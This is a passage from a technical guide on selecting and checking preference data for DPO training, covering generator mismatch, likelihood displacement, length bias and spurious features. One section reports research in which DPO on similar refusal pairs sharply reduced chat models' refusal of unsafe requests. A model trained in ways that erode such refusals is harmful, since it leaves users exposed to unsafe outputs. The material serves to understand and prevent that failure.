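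They attribute the failure to the policy copying one generator's style, a risk that Cui and colleagues tried to reduce in UltraFeedback by mixing models. Suppose a model uses some feature, such as headings, in a share $p_c$ of its chosen responses, while the other model uses it in a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. A rule that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

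$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the model that writes the chosen responses uses headings in 80% of them and the other model uses headings in 30%, a rule that picks the response with headings, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. In a varied pool, the rule is less reliable because the model that uses more headings writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Curci and colleagues report that adding generators recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested, even without a judge.

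These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose data from one pair of models performed as well as judged data. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller or older models, with different generators and a version of the loss that divides by response length. They did test Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair used for Dolci Think, but trained different students on it. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the discrepancy, so a developer who relies on a single pair of generators should compare the result with that from a more varied set.

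### How far the findings conflict

The two 2025 studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both found that very poor chosen responses limit the gain. The weakest UltraFeedback set that Pan and colleagues tested, in which low-rated responses were chosen over the worst ones, still raised the five-test mean from 54.5 to 59.8, as delta learning predicts. Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than the one they trained, helped less than the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses alone would suggest.

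Once the chosen responses were at least as good as the model's own, Pan and colleagues saw scores continue to rise as the responses improved, whereas Geng and colleagues saw them level off. The choice of tests explains part of the difference. When Pan and colleagues raised the chosen response from low to best, about half of the total improvement came from AlpacaEval 2 and more than a quarter from TruthfulQA, while GSM8K and IFEval improved by only about one point each. Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven tests, most of which measure knowledge, reasoning or code.

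The two teams also varied quality in different ways. Pan and colleagues ranked five responses to each prompt using a reward model, while Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all the responses. A reward model may select for features that an AlpacaEval judge scores highly, whereas a larger generator writes every response in its own style. The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable either, because one team measured them in reward points and the other on a five-point scale.

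An experiment could settle the question by using one set of prompts and one judge, testing chosen responses below, at and above the model's own level, and varying the gap between chosen and rejected responses at each level from almost zero to very wide. It would report chat scores and task scores separately. For now, the evidence supports using chosen responses that are near the model's level or better, and clearly better than the rejected ones. Money spent on still better chosen responses is most likely to improve chat quality.

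### Wide gaps and difficult pairs

The usual way to get a clear gap is to sample several responses and pair the best with the worst. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, which found that pairing the best response with a random other one performed similarly on several tasks. They also cite *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that moderate gaps help.

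Using the worst response as the rejected one may add little, because it widens the score gap but leaves the chosen response the same. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of four responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it, so drawing more samples improves the chosen response. With 16 samples, rejecting the worst response nearly doubles the average gap, from 1.88 standard deviations when the rejected response is picked at random from the other 15 to 3.53.

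The worst response's flaws may also be uninformative. Geng and colleagues noticed that their small models sometimes repeated the same tokens until they reached the length limit. A policy that never does this learns little from being trained against it. It can learn more from a competent answer with a mistake in the fourth step, because it might make that mistake itself.

A pair can be difficult in two ways that call for different treatment. Sometimes the responses are so similar in quality that the judge can't rank them reliably. The label is then close to random, and another vote or a checker will help more than further training. In other cases the label is right, but the model can't yet produce or recognise the better response. A proof that uses methods far beyond the model's ability may teach it only to imitate how a proof looks.

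Difficult pairs and mislabelled ones can both have a high loss, so removing the highest-loss pairs discards some of the most useful examples along with the errors. The two harmful Qwen pairings are a reason to suspect pairs in which both responses are far above the model's level, but they don't prove that removing such pairs would help. The gap between the generators in those pairings was also small, so the pairings differed from the others in more than difficulty.

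Rules for choosing problems in reinforcement learning don't transfer directly to DPO. For Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage, Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that the 7B model solved in more than five of eight attempts. That method learns from differences in reward among the model's own attempts, so a problem the model always solves gives no gradient. A DPO pair for the same problem can still give a gradient, because the rejected response may come from another model.

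### A selection procedure

The following procedure assumes a file of scored responses, with at least four for most prompts.

1. Have the model that DPO will train answer a few hundred of the prompts, and score its answers with the same judge. This shows whether the candidates are below, near or above its own level, both overall and for each subject.
2. Take the highest-scoring response as chosen. If it is far below the model's usual level, generate better candidates or drop the prompt. Slightly weaker responses are acceptable when the gap is clear. For a chat model it is worth paying for stronger ones.
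3. For the rejected response, pick one whose score is lower by more than the judge's own inconsistency, which the developer can measure by scoring some responses twice. The Tülu 3 rule of taking a random lower-rated response is a sensible default. The figure of 0.55 from delta learning is a difference between the averages of two models, so it doesn't work as a cut-off for individual pairs.
4. Set aside pairs in which both responses are far above the model's level, and train with and without them. Delete them only if the model improves. Have a person or a checker look at a sample first, since some will be labelling errors.
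5. Check that the chosen responses don't all come from the same generator. If no judge is available and model size has to decide the labels, use several pairs of larger and smaller models from different families. Size is a poor guide where the larger model is worse, as with the jailbreaks, so check the direction of the gap separately for safety.
6. Train on the selected pairs and on an equal number of random pairs from the same file, with the same settings and more than one seed. Try a smaller selection too, because the best number of pairs for Olmo 3 depended on when training stopped. If the selected pairs don't beat the random ones on the tests that matter for the product, keep the simpler rule.

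## Matching the responses to the model being trained

A correctly labelled preference pair with a clear quality gap can still make the model worse. The risk is higher when another model wrote the responses, because training on them can shift the policy's own answers in ways that no judge has assessed.

### Two ways to satisfy one pair

In the worked example from the first section, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 4, which gave a margin of 0.6 at a beta of 0.1. If the chosen response's log-probability instead falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 11, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 11), which is again 0.6. The loss is therefore the same, although the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable than under the reference model.

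Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

Probabilities add up to one, so if the compared responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset contains only a preference for A over B, with no information about the quality of C. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80, because A is three times as probable as B in both. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a family of policies that all minimise the DPO loss on the same data.

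A long response with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so making that response alone less likely would free almost no probability for others. The danger comes from shared parameters, because an update that makes one response less likely usually also makes many similar ones less likely.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm also makes it easier to widen the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected response than by raising that of the chosen one. Halving the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the margin as much as doubling the chosen response's from 0.3 to 0.6. And the chosen response's log-probability can't rise above zero, while the rejected response's can fall without limit.

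### Where the probability goes

The effect of lowering a response depends on how likely the model was to write it. Take one position in a rejected response, where the model could continue with any of four tokens. A gradient step that lowers one token raises the raw scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the results are:

| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
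|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

If the model itself wrote the rejected response, the token is often A, the continuation the model already favours, and lowering A's probability raises that of the alternatives. A different model is more likely to have written D. Lowering D's probability mostly raises A's, and B and C become less likely although nothing in the data counts against them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying this pattern, which they call the squeezing effect. The example leaves out the push on the chosen response, which exactly cancels the effect at the first token where the two responses differ. After that token, the responses have different contexts, so the two pushes no longer cancel.

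Razin and colleagues found displacement even without long responses or text from another model. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and was paired with a one-word chosen answer and a one-word rejected answer. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
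|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Displacement is called benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" is benign. It is catastrophic if a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts answering "Yes", which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

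They explain this geometrically. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. The DPO gradient moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. If No is chosen and Never rejected, the difference is +1, so the hidden state moves towards agreement. A step of size 2 adds 2 to the score of Yes, takes 2 from No and takes 4 from Never. Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 become about 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001. No is now about 126 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but Yes has become the most likely answer. In a real model the tokens' vectors also change, which raises the chosen token's score directly, so the outcome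 depends on which effect is larger.

### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

The same team then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the model being trained wrote two responses. A judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. Both chat models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

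DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. When a model learns to prefer one refusal to another, refusals as a group can lose probability, much as "No" did. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the result, because none of the data rewarded helpfulness.

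These pairs were on-policy. The team also trained on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a range of other models and had human labels. They found no displacement and no loss of refusals. So a pair can suit the model's style and still cause displacement if its two responses are too similar. Using responses from other models is a separate problem, and fixing either problem can introduce the other.

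To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues compare hidden states. Add up the model's hidden states over all the tokens of the chosen response and call the total $H_c$, then do the same for the rejected response to get $H_r$. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Calculating it takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

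They tested the score by training three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, taken from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden states, didn't predict the falls.

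The raw score also rises when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because nearly all the products of hidden states are positive. For filtering, Razin and colleagues therefore replace the two sums with per-token averages. On the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals scored higher under this version than pairs with one of each.

### When the two responses share most of their text

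Corrections create the most similar pairs. Suppose the chosen response reads "17 × 3 = 51, so the school needs 51 chairs" and the rejected one has 41 in both places. The two texts are identical up to the equals sign, so their log-probabilities cancel there and that part has no effect on training. The useful training signal comes from the first number after it, where DPO raises the probability of 51 and lowers that of 41.

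The words "so the school needs" follow the number in both responses. DPO raises their probability after the correct number, 51, and lowers it after the wrong one, 41. The model's hidden states are nearly the same in both places, so each push also affects the other response. A push on a token is proportional to one minus its current probability. If the model gives these words a probability of 0.95 after 51 and 0.80 after 41, the downward push is four times as large as the upward one (0.20 against 0.05), and the correct solution can lose probability on words that contain no mistake.

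*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies that attribute the problem to similar pairs, although each measured similarity differently. It also suggests why the problem is worse in mathematics than in chat. Only a few responses to a mathematical problem are correct, so when a correct solution loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it. Edit distance predicts nothing in UltraFeedback, but that doesn't rule out similarity as a cause, because the dataset contains mostly independent answers and few corrections of a single error.

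### How much harm displacement does

DPO has improved many models even as their chosen responses became less probable, and Razin and colleagues accept that this displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction following. Later experiments have mostly also found it to be common, but how much harm it does is less certain.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A moderate fall in the chosen responses' probability was therefore compatible with slightly better summaries, but the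 summaries became clearly worse than the original model's as the fall continued.

Their theory starts from the observation, also made in *C2-DPO*, that the DPO loss follows equally well from an objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on the compared responses. For a response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value, the KL term is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, and not at $t = 1$. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible responses, because their probabilities must add up to one, but a penalty on only two responses favours lowering both. If some response outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the best policy under this objective cuts both to 37% of their reference probability or less.

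Pipano and colleagues replace $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. This gives a loss called SquaredPO, in which a response's implicit reward is $\beta \log t / t$. With a beta of 0.1, a rejected response whose log-probability falls by 3 adds about 6.0 to the margin, compared with 0.3 in DPO, so the pair counts as learned before either response has moved far. Among chosen responses whose probability was falling, the share that kept falling dropped to 4.21%, and the win rate was still 51.0% after four epochs. After one epoch, however, SquaredPO scored no better than DPO on the Reddit summaries or on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer who trains for only one epoch may gain nothing from switching.

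*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on training pairs. Its remedy is to multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below one, so that lowering that response's probability reduces the loss less.

Authors also use "displacement" for different things. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, applies it to a DPO run in which the chosen response's implicit reward rose at first and then fell steadily to about +2, while the rejected response's reached −25. An implicit reward of +2 means that the chosen response is still more probable than under the reference model, so this is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

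### SFT on the chosen responses first

When preference data came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues used SFT on the chosen responses. This brings the reference model closer to the data, but the policy can still move away from it during later training.

For responses drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. Better SFT makes the chosen responses more like draws from the reference model, so any later change to the model is more likely to lower their average log-probability.

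*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested this with pairs in which people had written both responses. In all four combinations of model and dataset, DPO widened the margin between preferred and rejected responses while making human responses less likely overall. After SFT on human responses from the same pool, DPO moved the models' own output away from human writing in all four cases. Without that SFT, DPO moved the output closer to human writing in three of the four. Displacement also occurred both with and without SFT on the chosen answers in Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments.

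SFT can also make a model worse when the responses are weak. Geng and colleagues' Llama model lost almost eight points on average after SFT on chosen responses from weaker models, although DPO on the same pairs helped. Running SFT first makes sense if the chosen responses are better than the model's own and the developer wants the model to write like them, but it does not fix displacement.

### New responses from the current model

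Sampling both responses from the model that DPO will train removes the mismatch, at least at the start of training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by the smaller aya-3B, with everything else unchanged. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly lower. When trained on its own responses, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings.

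*CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality. The smaller model's responses may still have been worse, although aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses.

A developer can also sample one batch before training and mix it with an existing dataset, as Pan and colleagues describe. This takes less computation than replacing every response, and replacing a tenth of the pairs was enough to raise chat scores in their experiments. Whatever the share, the refusal experiment suggests that a difference in scores is not enough reason to pair two samples. If nearly all of the model's answers to a prompt are refusals, the developer needs more samples, a higher sampling temperature or a response from another source to get a real contrast.

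### Rewriting the model's own response

A rewrite keeps most of the model's wording and changes only what was wrong. In *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese dataset for supportive conversations, a rewriting model improves only one named quality of the original response and preserves the context, the purpose of the turn and the core meaning. Each pair uses the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. If the rewriting model were free to fix everything, the pair would mix corrections with changes in tone, added detail and greater length, and nobody could tell which of these the policy had learned.

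A narrow rewrite also shares much of its text with the original response, which encourages displacement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P2-DPO* that when an edit is small, the gradients of the two responses are nearly equal, so their difference gives a weak signal. Rewriting therefore works best where the mistake can be isolated and the developer monitors the chosen response's log-probability or adds a loss term to keep it from falling. Because another model writes the correction, the corrected passage may still be improbable for the policy.

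### A term that protects the chosen response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and others proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the method to the finding that DPO can lose accuracy when the two responses differ by only a few edits. Write $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is

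$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(h_c - h_r - \lambda \max(0, -h_c)\big)\Big)$$

If the chosen response gains 2 and the rejected one loses 4, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's, 0.44. If the chosen response loses 5 and the rejected one loses 11, a $\lambda$ of 5 makes the penalty 25. The margin falls from 0.6 to −1.9, the loss rises to 2.04, and the next update pushes the chosen response up six times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the range of $\lambda$ in the original work as 5 to 500. At the upper end, the penalty outweighs the preference even if the chosen response falls only slightly.

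The abbreviation DPOP usually means DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalises the response that the reference model would produce by always taking its most likely next token.

A simpler option is to add to the DPO loss an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that such a term largely prevented the fall when training with a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length, though it didn't test whether the fall would have occurred without the term. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term stopped the loss of refusals, but filtering the data increased refusals by more. Both kinds of protection keep the policy close to the chosen text, so how well they work depends on the quality of that text.

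### Filtering and weighting pairs

Razin and colleagues filtered the refusal data by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that, refusals fell again. The same cut-off may not suit a general chat dataset, where the team didn't test filtering. For refusals, a developer may be able to skip the scores and use the judge's labels alone to select pairs with one refusal and one answer, since most of the low-scoring pairs were of this kind.

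Weighting pairs is an alternative to discarding them. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes WPO, a 2024 method that multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that is higher when the current policy is more likely to write the responses. The training software treats the weight as a constant when calculating the gradient, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by making both responses so improbable that the pair no longer counted. WPO addresses responses that are unlike the model's own, but not pairs whose responses are too similar, since two near-identical refusals from the model itself would receive high weights.

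### Methods without a reference model

SimPO and ORPO, both from 2024, use the same preference pairs as DPO but need no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks the chosen one to lead by a target $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

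Under DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, however improbable its text. Under SimPO, the starting loss depends on how the model ranks the pair by average log-probability per token. Suppose a chosen response from another model averages −1.5 and the rejected response averages −0.35. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the pair starts with a loss of 3.34 and nearly the maximum gradient weight. Mismatched pairs can therefore dominate the early updates, and SimPO's loss has no reference term to limit how far they move the policy.

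ORPO combines an SFT loss on the chosen response with a preference term, so one training stage replaces SFT and DPO. The preference term compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses, where $p$ is the exponential of a response's average per-token log-probability.

To compare these losses on the opening example, suppose both responses have 100 tokens and start at log-probabilities of −40 and −35.

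| Loss | Chosen +2, rejected −4 | Chosen −5, rejected −11 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| SimPO, beta 2 and gamma 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| DPO-Shift, factor of 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DPO plus an SFT loss of equal weight | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| ORPO, preference term weighted 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| DPO-Positive, lambda 5 | 0.44 | 2.04 |

Removing the reference model doesn't solve the problem, since SimPO's loss distinguishes the two outcomes no better than DPO's. ORPO's loss does distinguish them, but almost entirely because it includes an SFT term. Razin and colleagues extended their analysis of displacement to SimPO and left ORPO for later work.

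### Measuring the mismatch before training

Before the first update, DPO's margin is zero for every pair, so a developer can't use the training log to detect a mismatch between the responses and the model. The developer can instead check the log-probabilities from which the margin is computed, and will already have these if they stored the reference model's values in advance.

One way to check whether the starting model would write text like the dataset's is to sample its response to each of a few hundred prompts and compare their average log-probability per token with those of the chosen and rejected responses. If the model's own responses average −0.4 and the chosen responses average −1.8, the chosen responses are much less natural for the model. The chosen and rejected responses need separate averages because many datasets take the two from different sources.

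The second check is the reference margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the starting model. A negative margin means that the model gives the rejected response a higher probability. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calculated the margin for all of UltraFeedback. Even with a Llama-3-8B model that had already had preference training, about 45% of pairs had a negative margin. Guessing would give about 50%, so the total log-probability was a poor predictor of which response the judge had preferred.

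Length distorts these totals. A chosen response of 400 tokens at −0.5 each totals −200, while a rejected one of 200 tokens at −0.6 each totals −120. The margin is −80, although the model gives the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token. Both the total and the average are worth recording.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows how far two datasets can differ. They wanted to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, from describing things that aren't there. The off-policy pairs came from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections. The team also had the model write two kinds of pairs for the same images and questions, without human labels:

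- For focus pairs, the model wrote the chosen response with an extra close-up of the region it was attending to, and the rejected one with that region partly erased.
- For robustness pairs, it wrote the chosen response from the clean image and the rejected one from a noisy copy. For the chosen response, the team also strengthened the tokens that the clean image made more likely.

They then calculated each pair's implicit preference strength (IPS) under the untrained model.

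| | RLHF-V | Focus pairs | Robustness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IPS | −58.52 | 12.35 | 45.58 |
| Standard deviation | 147.08 | 25.61 | 60.56 |
| Share of negative values | 68.3% | 8.5% | 44.2% |

The paper doesn't give a formula for IPS, but its use and the size of its values suggest that it is the reference margin summed over all tokens. If so, DPO has to overcome a lead of 58.5 for the rejected response in the average RLHF-V pair. At the team's beta of 0.1, a combined change of 30 in the log-probabilities in favour of the chosen response gives an implicit margin of 3 and reduces the gradient weight to 0.05, but the rejected response still leads by 28.5. The weight falls to about 0.003 by the time the order reverses, so DPO almost stops learning from the pair before the model would favour the chosen response.

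Zhang and colleagues explain the difficulty differently, arguing that as the reference probability of a chosen response approaches zero, its implicit reward becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. That can't be true at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical then, so every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5.

A negative margin doesn't rule out successful training either. *AudioLens* (2026) trained an audio model to group speech recordings, and the margins started below zero but quickly became positive on both training and validation data. How far the margins are from zero matters more than their sign, and so does how widely they vary. The robustness pairs have the highest average IPS even though 44% of them have negative values, so a few very large values must account for much of the average.

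The trained models show a benefit, but the data doesn't account for all of it, because the full method also includes an extra loss and a weighting scheme. On HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucination, the share of correct answers rose from 48.2% to 55.6% with the full method and to 51.3% with DPO on RLHF-V. Without the extra loss, the model still scored 53.4%. But on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if objects are present in an image, it scored 86.2, slightly below the 86.4 from DPO on RLHF-V.

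The team also used the same log-probabilities to filter the data. They dropped pairs whose margin fell in the top or bottom 2.5%, along with any that contained a very improbable response, which left 5,446 of 5,733 pairs. To check the filter, they had a language model compare every pair with human answers to the same question. It judged 510 pairs to be faulty, of which the filter had removed 236. By this standard, 82% of the 287 discarded pairs were faulty, compared with 9% of the whole set, but more than half of the faulty pairs remained in the training data.

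## Checking a preference set before and during training

A preference label records which response won, but not why. DPO therefore rewards any feature more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not the judge cared about it. Suppose 70% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones contain a table, though the tables are unrelated to quality. Under the formula from Pan and colleagues, a beta of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of using a table by (0.7/0.4) ÷ (0.3/0.6), or 3.5. A model that used tables in 20% of its answers would then use them in 47%. At a beta of 0.1, the factor is 3.5 to the tenth power, and the best policy puts a table in practically every answer.

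Researchers call such a feature spurious, because it goes along with the label in the training data without making a response better.

### Length

Length is the easiest spurious feature to measure. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which preference training mainly taught models to write longer responses. One of them is *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

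DPO can make responses longer both because the labels favour long responses and because the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and an update raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen response gains 4 and the rejected one gains 2, so at a beta of 0.1 the margin grows by 0.2. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and a modified loss that separates length from the rest of the preference. In its experiments, this loss shortened responses by 10–40% and improved performance, which suggests that much of the extra length had not improved quality.

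To measure length bias in a dataset, a developer can count the tokens in both responses and calculate the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. A share of 62% means that always picking the longer response would match 62% of the labels. The developer needs to calculate this separately for each source and type of request, since a preference for long answers in one subset can cancel a preference for short ones in another. After training, the developer can compare the lengths of the SFT and DPO models' responses to the same prompts. DPO can amplify a trait far beyond its level in the examples, as it did with headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

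The most direct way to correct a length bias is to balance the pairs. The developer groups them by the difference in length between the two responses, then keeps equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response was chosen. If the longer response was chosen in 700 pairs in a group and the shorter one in 300, the developer keeps 300 of each and discards 400. When each prompt has several scored responses, the developer can lose fewer pairs by picking a rejected response that is close in length to the chosen one but scores clearly lower.

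Changing the loss keeps all the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a length-normalised loss as the default, and Hugging Face offers one as `sigmoid_norm`. Both losses divide a response's log-probability by its length in tokens. In the example above, each response would then gain 0.01 and the margin wouldn't change. But the labels would still favour long responses, so the policy could still learn to write them.

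A term inside the loss can offset the bias in the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(m + \lambda\big(f(y_c) - f(y_r)\big)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin, $f$ is a score for the unwanted feature and $\lambda$ is its weight. For example, if $f$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the chosen response is 150 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term adds 1.5, and the pair's gradient weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If the chosen response is 150 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.82. The policy then learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call the general method reward shaping and use it for features other than length.

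### Planted features under SFT, DPO and KTO

How much a spurious feature harms a model depends on the task and the training method. Shuieh and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built nine training sets with planted patterns. In some, the correct response always had an unnecessary feature, such as a date, that the rejected one lacked. In others, the correct responses came from a narrow range, such as sums whose answers all lie between 1 and 5.

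Each set had a version in which 10% of the pairs followed the pattern and another in which 90% did. The team trained three Llama 3 chat models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using SFT, DPO and KTO. They tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of questions than the training data covered. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% of pairs following the pattern.

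| Task | Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Certain common words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics | Answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document | A keyword in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a document | A date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
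| Questions about a document | Answers found only late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document | "No answer" always chosen | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Following instructions | A vocabulary of three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Following instructions | Word limit, with a fixed word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
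| Following instructions | Banned word, with a fixed word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT is stronger on document questions, while DPO and KTO do better in mathematics. SFT scored higher on most of the document sets, but it also had the two largest drops in accuracy in the study, both on document questions. DPO's accuracy never changed by more than three points.

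DPO's stability may be partly due to lighter training. The SFT runs lasted three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the DPO runs lasted one epoch at 0.000003, so DPO may have changed the models less. The results table doesn't include scores for the starting models, which would show whether it did. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model learned the pattern, since an answer with a needless date in it can still be correct.

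### Predicting what a model will learn

A developer with a real dataset usually doesn't know which patterns to test for, as the Scale team did. Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for unintended lessons in a dataset before training on it. Their main example was Dolci Instruct DPO, the set of about 260,000 pairs made for Olmo 3. The method takes its name from Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*.

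The broader of their two versions works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the SFT model's hidden states. This is a second network that describes each hidden state as a small number of active features out of about 65,000. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a table.
2. Group the features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 groups, which serve as concepts. A language model writes a description of each one.
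3. Score every concept in every pair. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. It scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The concept's score is the average over its features.
4. Sort the pairs into 512 topics by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response won.
5. For each topic and concept, take the average score inside the topic and subtract the average for the rest of the dataset. A positive result predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept in that topic.
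6. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and discard any result whose sign differs between them.

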